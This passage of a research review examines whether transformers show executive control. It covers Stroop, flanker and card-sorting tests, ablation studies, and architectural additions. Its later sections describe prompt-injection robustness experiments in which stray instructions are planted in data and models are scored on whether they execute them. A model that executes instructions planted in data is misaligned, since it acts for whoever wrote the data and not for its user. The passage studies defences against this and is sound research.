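By these standards, the ablations by Pandere and colleagues have the best controls. They compared the context heads with ten random sets of five heads from the same part of the network, and the random sets changed the rate of false answers by 3 points or less on average. In all six models, the context heads had a larger effect than any random set. The memory heads did in four, and both exceptions were versions of Llama. In some tests, they also replaced outputs with their average, which is less disruptive than setting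 them to zero. They did not test whether heads chosen on one subject, such as sport, have the same effect on another.

The ablations in *Instruction Anchor* have adequate controls for the claim that the selected heads matter more than random ones. The equations define each head's contribution separately, which is the right quantity to remove. The control would be stronger if the random heads came from the same layers as the selected heads, which were concentrated in the deeper layers. The model obeyed every prompt before ablation, so any disruption could only lower the score, but this was also true for the random heads. The IFEval and knowledge scores are good evidence that the damage was not general.

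The tests of the router head on four further datasets have the same purpose as Huang's second half of the examples. The results for the promotion heads show that not every head improves both kinds of answer when multiplied by 10. But Hua and colleagues chose the router head from hundreds of candidates, and their comparison across datasets includes no random heads. The gains of 1 to 3 points on some datasets are therefore much less secure than the gains of 9 to 10 points on CIFAR images. The circuit-selector claim is not backed by any ablation.

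Null results need similar caution. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding where the current token occurred before. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that disabling the five clearest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the benefit the models got from repetition, so other components must have supplied the rest. Zhang and colleagues saw almost no change when they blocked the few heads common to image and text requests, but a general selector spread over many more heads could have produced the same result.

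## 2025 and 2026: Stroop tests and the claim that transformers lack executive control

Patel and colleagues inferred that transformers lack executive control because accuracy on the Stroop task fell as word lists got longer. They did not examine any model's internals, so their argument depends on whether anything else could explain the fall.

### Lists of one to forty words

Each model received an image of a list and an instruction to read the words or name the colours. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes five kinds of list: words in matching ink, words in conflicting ink, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and strings of the letter X. The lists had one to 40 items. The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

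According to the PNAS Nexus press release, when every word named a different colour from its ink, GPT-4o identified 91 percent of the ink colours correctly on five-word lists, 57 percent on ten-word lists and 15 percent on 40-word lists. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* adds that on 20-word lists, GPT-4o scored 22 percent and Claude 76 percent. Claude fell to 24 percent on 40-word lists. People stay at about 95 percent even in tests that last up to an hour.

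Mixed lists were even harder, and accuracy on their conflicting words fell to nearly zero. Some news coverage confuses the two conditions. Dolan reports accuracy on incongruent lists as 1 percent for GPT-4o at 20 and 40 words, and 10 percent for Claude at 40 words. These figures contradict the press release and appear to come from the mixed lists.

The models were almost perfect at reading the words at every length and at naming the colours of the X strings. heise online's *Stroop effect* reports that the models named every colour correctly only for the X strings, which implies at least a few errors on the office words. Unrelated words interfere with ink naming in people too. For words in matching ink, heise online describes a drop in accuracy at 40 words, but the paper's abstract calls accuracy "excellent".

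In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements. The exception was GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode, which could write and run a program that did the task flawlessly. We cannot infer from these results how models released since then would perform.

The press release also shows a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a conflicting list of ten words without instruction. Claude recognised the Stroop task and paired each word with a colour, but got three colours wrong. Patel and colleagues suggest that recognising the task is not enough to engage the mechanisms that resolve conflict. However, this is a single conversation, and the model had no instruction to follow.

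### The argument from a soft constraint

Patel's explanation to Dolan was that transformers have no explicit mechanism for top-down modulation. In humans, he argues, a goal sets priorities among competing representations from the outset and inhibits the habitual response. He says transformer attention can only give the habit less weight, a "soft constraint" that becomes too weak on a long list, so the model goes back to reading the words.

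Attention is soft in that its formula never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, but the weight can be negligible. If an attention head's scaled score for the ink label is 10 points higher than its score for the word, the ink label receives about 22,000 times as much weight.

Human control is also soft in this sense, since people slow down when the word conflicts with the ink, which they would not do if they could shut the word out completely. A soft constraint can still produce the correct answer if it is strong enough, so the difference between people and these models may be how strong the constraint is.

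The effect of list length is better evidence for Patel's claim than the distinction between soft and hard constraints. People can name the colours of all 100 conflicting items on Stroop's sheet with few errors, but GPT-4o could manage five items and not 20. The models therefore had a real weakness, but it may have a cause other than a missing control mechanism.

### Possible causes of the collapse

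If the reported percentages are shares of items, GPT-4o named about 4.6 colours correctly on five-word lists, 5.7 on ten-word lists, 4.4 on 20-word lists and 6 on 40-word lists. The number could stay roughly constant if the model named the first few colours correctly and then started reading the words, which would be a failure to persist with the task.

Claude's results do not fit that explanation. It got about 15 colours right on 20-word lists but fewer than 10 on 40-word lists. If Claude had only drifted away from the instruction as its answer went on, it would still have got about 15 of the first 20 items right on a long list. The longer list must have made even the early items harder, which accuracy at each position would show directly.

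One possible reason is that a longer list of words looks more like a page of text. Image-processing models have presumably had a lot of practice transcribing text and very little naming the ink colours of 40 words in a row. The tendency to read the words might therefore get stronger as the list grows, until a task signal of the same strength can no longer overcome it.

A weakening task signal could have the same effect. In the 1990 network, a low task input produces reading errors even though no part is missing. Researchers could test this in a language model by repeating the instruction beside every few words or boosting attention to it. If accuracy recovered, the model must already have had the means to follow the instruction. Repeating instructions at every turn prevented most of the decline in the conversations that Venkateswaran and Contractor studied, though those tasks did not involve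 ink colours.

Another possibility is that the models lost their place in the list. A model that skips one word will give every later answer for the wrong item, so it would be correct about as often as if it guessed at random, which is 14 to 25 percent of the time with four to seven colours. The scores of 15 and 24 percent on the longest conflicting lists are in that range. But the near-zero scores on mixed lists are well below it, which suggests that the models were reading the words. The models also kept their place in lists of 40 X strings, which have fewer distinguishing features than words.

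Researchers could check for misplaced answers by scoring the form of an answer separately from its content. Cohen and Kincaid do something similar in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026). They use the Implicit Association Test, which measures how associations between concepts affect the way people sort words, and separate whether a model follows the response format from whether its answer is consistent with the task. For a 40-word Stroop list, the equivalent would be to set aside any answer that names only 38 colours.

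The X strings show that the models could see 40 colours and report them in order. They are weaker evidence that the models were still following the instruction, since nothing competed with the colours. They also do not rule out that a model's visual component fails to pass on the ink colour when the shape is a word. Training a classifier to recover each ink colour from the model's activations, as Hua and colleagues did for objects in photographs, would show whether the colour was still available.

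In the n-back task, another psychological test, a participant says whether the current letter matches the one n steps earlier. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis for the point that models with enough memory for this task can still fail it because they misunderstand it. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation for failures on the Stroop lists, because GPT-4o did well on five words with the same instruction. But a model could still interpret the instruction differently when it comes with a page of text.

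An architectural explanation doesn't have to involve a missing controller. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) found that attention spreads over more positions as n increases in the n-back task, and suggest that this might limit performance. If the same thing happens on long Stroop lists, sharper attention might help more than a separate control module.

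The difference between the two main models also suggests that architecture is not the whole explanation. With 20 words, Claude was more than three times as accurate as GPT-4o, although both are transformers. Architecture may set an upper limit on performance, but training or some other difference between the models evidently affects how soon they fail.

### More training and task-specific gating

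"We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," Patel told Dolan, adding that models with more training data could probably handle longer lists reliably. He argues that they would do so through task-specific gating learned from extensive exposure, whereas general control does not depend on heavy training.

This claim is narrower than the one in the abstract that Neuroscience News reprints, which asserts a fundamental limit. If more training would remove the collapse, the collapse is not evidence that the architecture cannot support the behaviour. The question would then be whether what a transformer learns on one conflict task transfers to others.

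The Stroop lists do not test Patel's prediction. A suitable experiment would train a model on long lists of coloured words and then test it on a different conflict, such as reporting letter size when the word BIG appears in small type and SMALL in large type. If only colour naming improved, the prediction would be correct. However, the training would have to be broad enough to make the test fair, because Rougier and colleagues found that even a network with a separate prefrontal layer generalised much worse after training on two tasks than after training on four.

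People also develop the ability to maintain goals over time, as Patel says, and by adulthood they have followed many instructions that went against their habits. A person who does the Stroop task well without specific training may be drawing on that experience.

### Written Stroop and flanker tests

Models also fail on conflict trials without images or long lists. Hou and colleagues gave a written Stroop task to 54 models. In about 84 percent of the errors on conflict trials, the models answered with the word itself, so most of these errors were failures to override reading rather than random mistakes.

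Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict lowered scores by about 4 points more than it did in people, compared with 32 points more for the whole group of models. The 95 percent interval for the large models runs from −3 to 14, so the data are compatible with no difference. This is evidence against the idea that all transformers share a large deficit, at least on single items. But nine models is a small sample, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable overall relationship between a model's size and its interference.

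They also tested whether scores on related tasks correlate, as they might if models differed in a general capacity for control. They grouped the Stroop task with the flanker task and a go/no-go task, in which participants respond to one colour and hold back for others. Predicting a score from a model's overall performance and its other scores in the same group gave only 3 percent less error than predicting it from overall performance alone. That gain was not reliable, and about 15 percent of random groupings did at least as well. These results do not support a general control ability in models, but a test with only three control tasks could easily miss one.

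*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reported large failures on the flanker task. Six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters had to give one response if the middle letter of a string was X or C, and another if it was B or V. They responded correctly to nearly all congruent strings, such as XXCXX, but to only 40 to 60 percent of incongruent strings, such as BBCBB. People get about 93 to 96 percent of the incongruent strings right.

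Random guessing cannot explain the near-perfect congruent scores, because a guess would be right only half the time. Trouble finding the middle letter could explain both the congruent and incongruent scores, since every letter in a congruent string calls for the same response. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have difficulty with the concept of the centre. If so, part of this failure has nothing to do with inhibiting a response.

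Averaging across models can hide interference as well as exaggerate it. In the flanker task used by Hou and colleagues, conflict lowered the average model's accuracy by only 6.5 points more than it lowered people's, a difference that was not reliable. However, only 18 of the 54 models scored reliably above chance on congruent trials, and the rest had little accuracy to lose on the harder, incongruent ones. Among the 18, conflict lowered accuracy by 32 points more than it did in people.

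Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, used the same kind of task as Patel but reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that some form of human-like executive function had emerged in models that process images and text. They tested 108 such models on three conflict tasks, including Stroop and flanker tasks, and on harder versions of each. The models' performance corresponded closely to that of people under limited resources.

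The two groups could disagree partly because a congruency effect is ambiguous. It shows that the irrelevant word or letter competes with the right answer. But a network with no control, which always read the word, would show the largest possible effect, with perfect accuracy on congruent trials and zero on incongruent ones. Better evidence for control is accuracy on incongruent trials well above what the habit alone would produce. GPT-4o met that standard with five words and barely met it with 40.

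### When a familiar word gets a new meaning

Patel told Dolan that few tasks share the Stroop task's strong competition between a practised response and an instructed one. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) studied a case from ordinary language use, where a document gives a familiar word a temporary meaning. For example, a prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", and the habitual one is "hospital".

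Wang measured how strongly the model prefers the right answer:

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital).

A control prompt has the same question but defines a word with weaker associations, such as "class", as "forest". The interference is S in the control prompt minus S in the conflict prompt. For Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, S averaged 16.6 over the control prompts and was 8.0 in the conflict prompt, so the interference was 8.6. Even in the conflict prompt, the model gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". Counting only wrong answers would have missed the interference, much as measuring only people's accuracy misses most of the Stroop effect.

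All 11 models, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, showed interference on average, ranging from 1.3 to 2.7. After adjusting for other differences, Wang found less interference in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. Interference increased with the model's usual preference for the habitual answer, which supports the view that habit strength matters. But this relationship did not hold when the new meaning was the word's opposite, as in "small means big", the case Wang considers the closest analogue of the Stroop task.

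For these opposites, Wang used activation patching in five small models to find out what restores the right answer. Copying activations from the control prompt at the defined word, its new meaning and the later question word restored 92 to 106 percent of the preference that conflict had removed. When Wang took only the activation at the new meaning from a different item, recovery fell in all 142 cases.

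The scores for the two answers explain the difference. In Gemma-2-2B, the matching patch lowered the habitual answer's score by 3.7 and left the right answer's score almost unchanged. The mismatched patch lowered the habitual answer's score by 6.0, but it lowered the right answer's score by 8.0.

Inhibiting a habit, which Patel emphasises, is therefore not enough to follow an instruction, because the model also has to keep the instructed answer available. The experiment does not fully explain how the model does this, because the activation from another item usually came from a different new meaning. It may have added a wrong answer as well as removing support for the right one.

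### Whether reasoning and code count as control

Newer models can write out intermediate reasoning or run code before they answer. Patel argues that both methods bypass the Stroop task, because the point of the test is to suppress reading. He compares these models to a person who blurs their vision or uses a tool to avoid reading the words.

This is convincing for code that measures the colour of pixels. The program never reads the word, so it has no conflict to resolve, and its perfect score is not evidence about the model's attention. But a model that chooses to use such a program is still acting on the instruction. It has executive control in the broad sense of pursuing a goal despite a habit, even if it has not shown the specific ability the Stroop task measures.

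Written reasoning is harder to dismiss because the same transformer produces it, and the word can interfere with each step. A model that writes "the ink is red, ignore the word" puts the instruction close to the item it is working on, which makes the instruction easier to attend to in later steps. This could be a way of maintaining a goal, and it resembles the reminders that Cohen and colleagues thought people might use when a task is new. But if the model first lists the ink colours in the image and then copies the list, the conflict occurs while it is making the list. To assess control, researchers would need to examine how the model resolved the conflict at that step.

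de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, tested whether reasoning helps on the flanker task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 97.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 91.7 | 63.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, with reasoning | 99.4 | 98.5 |

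The Llama comparison changes two things at once, because the reasoning version also had extra training on the outputs of another model, DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen comparison seems cleaner, because the researchers describe switching reasoning on and off in the same model. Qwen's weights were evidently good enough for the task, and producing intermediate text let the model use them more reliably.

The reasoning was inefficient, however, running to hundreds or thousands of tokens for a task that people do in about half a second. It was also equally long for congruent and incongruent strings, so conflict did not increase the amount of reasoning. One model's output raised the possibility that the middle letter might be the third in the sequence instead of the exact centre, which supports the suspicion that finding the centre was part of the difficulty.

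Reasoning helped much less on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which the sorting rule changes. Healthy adults sort about 77 percent of cards correctly. The reasoning version of Llama scored 14 to 30 percent, depending on the prompt, and the ordinary version scored 28 to 33 percent. Qwen3-8B with reasoning reached 53 percent with its best prompt. The models often failed to finish reasoning within 30,000 tokens, and their reasoning sometimes contradicted the advice in the prompt.

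It is not clear that these failures come from an inability to drop an old rule. In the 2025 paper, between 31 and 50 percent of the answers from six models followed the previous rule. In the 2026 paper, the same six models did so at most 10 percent of the time, and most of their errors followed no identifiable rule. This discrepancy makes the card sorting results a poor basis for diagnosing a particular fault in control.

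The same models could repeat 50 digits in order almost perfectly, far more than the seven or so people can manage. This supports Patel's view that better memory alone does not provide control. Having the instruction in the text is not enough if the model does not use it to choose between competing answers.

### Conflict adaptation in models

The paper's abstract also reports "a failure to up-regulate control adaptively under rising interference". On a long conflicting list, a system like the one Botvinick and colleagues proposed would detect conflict on the early items and strengthen control for the later ones. The models got worse as the lists grew, but this does not rule out some adjustment from one item to the next, which could have been too small to offset the effect of length.

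The mixed lists suggest that the models adjust somewhat, handling conflict better when it is common, as people do. If Dolan's figures do come from those lists, GPT-4o correctly named the ink color of about 1 percent of conflicting words on mixed 20-word lists, but 22 percent when all 20 words conflicted. With 40 words, Claude scored 10 percent on the mixed lists and 24 percent on the fully conflicting ones.

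*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested whether a model does better on a conflicting colour word when the previous word also conflicted. Each image contained two colour words, and the model had to name both ink colours in order. The two words never shared a colour, either as ink or as a name, which rules out the repetitions that complicate many human experiments. Each image was a separate prompt, so the model could not learn during the experiment which ink usually went with a word.

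In 12 of 13 open models, the correct second colour was more probable after a conflicting first word than after a congruent one. The pattern was similar whether the words were side by side or one above the other. The exception was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which answered everything correctly, so the task was probably too easy for this model to reveal the effect.

Guessing among the colours in the image would have produced the opposite pattern, because an image with two conflicting words involves four colours, while one with a congruent word followed by a conflicting word involves only three.

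Hu acknowledges that conflict may make the task clearer. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" is correct for both reading and colour naming, but if the word is GREEN in red ink, "red" is correct only for colour naming. That answer stays in the model's context and can serve as a worked example of the task for the words that follow. The same process could explain the results on mixed lists, where the correct answers to congruent words are the same as those for reading.

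Replacing the first word with a string of Xs in red ink would test this explanation. The string would still make it clear that the task is to name colours, but there would be no word to conflict with the ink. If the second answer improved as much as it does after a conflicting word, clarification would explain the effect. If it improved less, conflict itself would have a role, as the 2001 theory requires.

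Hu also looked for the internal basis of the effect in InternVL 3.5, a model with 4 billion parameters. Hu used transcoders, which rewrite the computation of an MLP layer in terms of many sparse features. These transcoders came from the language model on which InternVL was built, so they may not fit its altered weights exactly. Hu grouped features that tended to be active together and found separate but overlapping groups for red ink and for the word RED. The word had more features than the ink in the early layers and fewer in the late layers.

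Another group, in layers 24 and 25, was more active on a conflicting second word if the first word had also conflicted. Hu set these features to zero and counted errors on the second word:

| First word | Second word | Errors before ablation | Errors after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | Conflicting | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 2.5% | 20.8% |

The ablation had little effect when the second word was congruent, so the features matter for getting conflict trials right. Behavioural tests cannot provide this kind of evidence. The features may be part of a control mechanism that the transformer learned without being designed to have one.

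The ablation is weaker evidence that these features produce the adaptation. If they did, removing them should have made errors about equally common after congruent and conflicting first words. The gap in error rates grew from 15 to 38 percentage points. The odds of an error were about 8.3 times as high after a congruent first word as after a conflicting one before the ablation, and still about 5.5 times as high afterward. Most of the adaptation must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the first answer in the text.

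It is also unclear how specific the features are to control. They are active in many contexts and have no clear meaning, and after the ablation the model sometimes wrote "ink" repeatedly instead of the second colour. Good performance on congruent words does not rule out general damage, because the word and the ink both give the right answer and a damaged model could rely on either. It would help to ablate equally active features from the same layers, and to check whether the model can still name the colours of X strings after the original ablation.

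## 2024 to 2026: language models with control built in

If transformers fail on conflict tasks because they have no explicit control mechanism, adding one should help. Patel told Dolan in June 2026 that the group had begun exploring how to build executive control into current architectures, but described no design. Other researchers have already tried two kinds of additions. Some change the network itself, while others surround an unchanged network with a program that manages its inputs and outputs. Patel's objection that tools and written reasoning are "bolted onto" a model that still makes the underlying errors applies only to the second kind.

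### Marking each token as instruction or data

A standard transformer gives a word the same initial vector, its embedding, whether the word is part of a request or part of a document that the request is about. The model has to infer which one the word belongs to from context, and it can make mistakes when a document contains a sentence that looks like a request.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, added this information to the embedding. Each token has one of four roles: system instruction (from the developer), user instruction, data, or the model's own output. The network learns one vector for each role and adds it to the token's embedding:

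x = e(token) + s(role).

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, the four vectors add only 16,384 parameters. This is the same operation as steering with an added vector, except that it happens at the input and the vector depends on each token's role.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama models on the same training data, with and without the role vectors. They then put a stray instruction into the data part of the input and measured how often the models ignored it. In the table, the models without role vectors used special tokens to mark where each part of the input began.

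| Training data | Position of stray instruction | Special tokens only | With role vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | End of the data | 50.6% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary | Beginning and end | 50.7% | 61.1% |
| With stray instructions to ignore | End of the data | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| With stray instructions to ignore | Beginning and end | 82.9% | 90.3% |

The role vectors helped in every row, but the training examples helped more. When the stray instruction appeared at both ends, a case the training examples did not cover, the examples alone added 32 points and the role vectors alone added 10.

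Wu and colleagues measured ordinary instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which model's answers are better. In the experiment above, the role vectors changed the score by at most 1.5 points. With a larger training set that included conflicts between instructions, the role vectors raised the score by about 4 points.

### Rotating the data

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding a vector to them. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For each data token, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters. When the researchers tried eight angles in one model,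 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

The researchers fine-tuned six pretrained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, without teaching them to ignore stray instructions. The unrotated versions had the same training data, along with special tokens and a prompt explaining which part was the instruction. The researchers tried the same range of training settings for every version and kept the settings that gave the lowest error on held-out data.

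The test for separation inserts an unrelated instruction, called a probe, into either the instruction or the data. Among the probes that the model executes in the instruction, the score is the share that it does not execute in the data. If a model executes 60 probes in the instruction and also executes 15 of them in the data, its score is 45/60, or 75 percent.

The rotation raised this score in all six models, by 12 to 44 points. In Qwen3 8B, the score rose from 45.3 to 71.4 percent. But a model can score well while executing few instructions, so ordinary instruction following must be measured separately. The table gives both the percentage of instructions executed in the separation test and the AlpacaEval score.

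| Model | Executed, ordinary | Executed, rotated | AlpacaEval, ordinary | AlpacaEval, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.8 | 39.1 | 80.3 | 78.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.3 | 61.9 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 63.0 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 72.6 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.9 | 66.3 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0 | 25.3 | 44.3 | 45.4 |

Zverev and colleagues describe performance as comparable and attribute the large drop in Mistral's score to a fragile measure. However, Llama 3.1's score also fell by 7 points, far more than the standard errors of about half a point. The rotation made the models better at leaving data alone but did not improve instruction following. Averaged over the six models, it lowered the first measure by about 3 points and left the second almost unchanged.

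The researchers also tested the role vectors of Wu and colleagues. The vectors did not consistently improve separation, and in Qwen3 they lowered it from 45.3 to 34.7 percent. They raised the AlpacaEval score in all six models, by about 4 points on average, but the share of instructions executed fell in five of the six. Whether a built-in control mechanism appears to help can therefore depend on which aspect of instruction following researchers measure.

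Experiments on the activations of Llama 3.1 suggest why the rotation worked. With the rotation, a linear classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the input, and the distinction stayed clearer through the later layers than in the other versions. In the ordinary model, which had learned the distinction without a built-in label but less well, the classifier became reliable only after several layers. With role vectors, the classifier was perfect at first, but its accuracy then fell to roughly the ordinary model's level.

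An experiment by Zverev and colleagues suggests that the rotation itself makes the model less likely to execute instructions in the data. When they gave a test instruction in the data unrotated embeddings, the model executed it almost twice as often.

### Why a role label is not a task unit

On a written Stroop card, "word: GREEN" and "ink: red" are both data, so both get the same role vector or rotation. The vector or rotation can keep the model from treating the card as a request, but it cannot make the model favour the ink over the word. The rest of the network still has to represent the task and apply it. These designs have no direct counterpart to the task units in the 1990 model.

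These models also depend on outside software to label the text. An email program can mark the user's request as an instruction and the emails as data, but a chatbot user may paste both into one message. Zverev and colleagues leave such cases for later work.

The conflict in these tests is mainly between an instruction with authority and one without it. Training can improve how models handle such conflicts without adding a new component. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes training on prompts that contain competing goals of different priority. The trained models were better at resisting the lower-priority goal in all ten categories of the test, with no noticeable loss on tasks without conflict. Built-in labels may still help, but these results weaken the case that they are necessary.

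### A planner built from six modules

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, put control outside the network. Their planner has six modules, and each is the same language model, usually GPT-4, with a different prompt and up to three examples. In its full form, it works like this:

1. The task decomposer sets a subgoal.
2. The actor proposes two moves.
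3. The monitor checks the moves against the rules and returns invalid ones to the actor with an explanation.
4. The predictor works out the state that each move would produce, and the search continues one move further.
5. The evaluator estimates how far each resulting state is from the goal, and the program picks the move that leads to the best one.
6. The orchestrator checks whether the planner has reached the subgoal or the final goal.

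Mondal and colleagues compare the monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, the predictor and evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex, and the task decomposer and orchestrator to the anterior prefrontal cortex. The parallel is loose for the monitor, which checks a single proposed move against written rules. In the theory of Botvinick and colleagues, the brain measures competition between responses without knowing which is correct. The monitor is closer to the rule Roelofs proposed, which checks a candidate answer against the goal.

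The main test was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The table gives the results for three disks, along with the average number of GPT-4 calls and tokens per problem. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write intermediate steps, and tree-of-thought is an earlier method that searches through possible steps.

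| Method | Solved | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with two examples | 46% | 1 | 811 | 190 |
| GPT-4 with chain-of-thought | 42% | 1 | 1,310 | 422 |
| Tree-of-thought | 6% | 46 | 26,650 | 7,524 |
| Planner | 74% | 149 | 109,090 | 14,544 |
| Planner, reusing earlier results | 77% | 42 | 47,242 | 2,766 |

GPT-4 without examples solved 11 percent. On four-disk problems, which were harder than any of the examples, the planner solved 24 percent and no version of GPT-4 alone solved more than 5 percent.

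Results on other tasks were mixed. On a block-stacking puzzle with misleading names for the objects and actions, the planner solved 27.4 percent of problems, while GPT-4 with chain-of-thought solved 10.6 percent. When the rewards in a route-finding task changed, the planner solved 48 percent, less than the 54 percent GPT-4 solved alone with examples.

Extra computation is an obvious alternative explanation for the planner's better results. Even its efficient version processed 58 times as many input tokens as GPT-4 prompted with two examples, and generated about 15 times as many output tokens. Tree-of-thought used a similar number of calls and did far worse, so more calls are not enough by themselves. But tree-of-thought also did worse than a single prompt, so it is a poor guide to what GPT-4 could do with that much computation. A better comparison would let GPT-4 revise its own answer under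 one general prompt until it had used as many tokens as the planner.

Removing modules gives more specific evidence. Without the monitor, the planner's success rate fell from 74 to 27 percent, and invalid moves rose from 0 to 31 percent. The success rate was 32 percent without the search and 50 percent without the task decomposer. Part of the decomposer's benefit could come from its prompt, which described a strategy for the puzzle. But giving that strategy to GPT-4 with chain-of-thought raised its score only from 42 to 50 percent, so the strategy does not explain the whole advantage.

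Every module uses the same model, so GPT-4 must already have been able to check a move against the rules. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* (2025), the journal version of the work, similarly argues that language models can often perform the component functions in isolation but struggle to coordinate them. This somewhat supports Patel's view that these models have a problem with control, not just knowledge. However, the experiments used versions of GPT-4 that came before models trained to reason at length, which can check their own moves within a single answer.

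### Controllers that check or weigh responses

External control can come from an ordinary program instead of a language model. *StateGate* (2026) describes a system for long tasks in which the prompt specifies only what to do, while a program checks how thoroughly the model has done it and blocks the next stage if the model has skipped something. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, the chance that a model will respect a written constraint falls exponentially as the text grows, but the reliability of an external check does not depend on length.

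*StateGate* concludes that only external checks effectively stop instructions from losing influence in long texts. This is too strong, since in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), extra attention to an instruction raised the share of a small model's long answers that stayed entirely in French from 31 to 94 percent. An external program can also enforce only what it can check. For a Stroop list, it could easily confirm that an answer contains 40 colour names, but it would have to do the task itself to confirm that they are the right colours.

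*PsychoAgent* (2026) uses the theory of conflict monitoring more directly. Its controller weighs the pressure from current emotion and vivid memories against the standards of an assigned personality before the system responds. The paper compares the controller to the anterior cingulate only in this function and does not claim to simulate the brain region.

### Gates and working memory inside the network

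*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) proposes connecting a transformer to a separate gate and a protected working memory. It argues that a transformer's context window, the text it can attend to, accumulates everything and gives no item special protection, whereas a brain can select what to maintain. This is a fair description of storage, but a transformer can also select at retrieval, as the small network of Traylor and colleagues did when it learned to give almost no attention to items marked "ignore". The proposal would need evidence that protecting a goal in storage works better than selecting it when needed.

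*A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026) reports results from a transformer with added modules named after brain regions. The transformer has two memory banks meant to specialise in different kinds of material. A gate modelled on the thalamus made almost no difference, changing one measure from 0.253 to 0.251. The banks specialised only with a prefrontal buffer, which keeps a running average of earlier activity. Without this lasting context, both banks received identical signals and remained alike.

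Like a task unit, the buffer biases processing towards one of two routes. But the result is about how memories become specialised and does not show that the network follows an instruction better when a habit opposes it.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test would train two transformers from scratch, one with a dedicated control part and one without. Both would need the same training data, including the same examples of conflict, because Wu and colleagues found that the right examples could help more than a change to the network. If the control part added parameters, the ordinary model should get the same number in its general-purpose layers, so that a benefit of size isn't mistaken for a benefit of control.

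The models should also use the same amount of computation per answer. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that extra computation can help a model deal with conflict. A controller that makes dozens of calls therefore has an advantage whatever its design. Researchers should put equal effort into tuning both models and train each from several random starting points, since chance differences in training can produce different mechanisms.

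The test must include conflicts that neither model saw in training, such as reporting letter size after training only on ink colours. Success on these conflicts would be evidence of the general control that Patel describes. Both models should also do the task without conflict, so that a difference in reading or vision is not mistaken for a difference in control.

The rotation study comes closest to this standard. Both versions had the same data, number of parameters and range of training settings, and the rotation requires very little computation. Neither version was trained to ignore stray instructions, so the separation test also used a conflict that was absent from training. But that test measured whether models can distinguish instructions from data, not whether they can follow an instruction that conflicts with a strong habit. The researchers also added the rotation after pretraining,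 when the models had already formed most of their habits.

Wu and colleagues' study has similar strengths and the same main limitation. The planner comparison does not hold the amount of computation equal, and *A Miniature Brain Transformer* measures a different outcome. In 2005, Rougier and colleagues compared networks of equal size with and without a prefrontal layer, but those networks were tiny and learned at most four tasks. None of these studies meets the full standard for executive control in a language model.

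Even if the model with the added part clearly performed better, that would not prove the part is necessary, because the ordinary model might match it with more training. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with several model sizes and amounts of data. If the gap closed as the models grew, the part would be a way to learn control sooner or with fewer resources. If the gap stayed the same or widened on conflicts not seen in training, that would be much stronger evidence that transformers need a dedicated mechanism.
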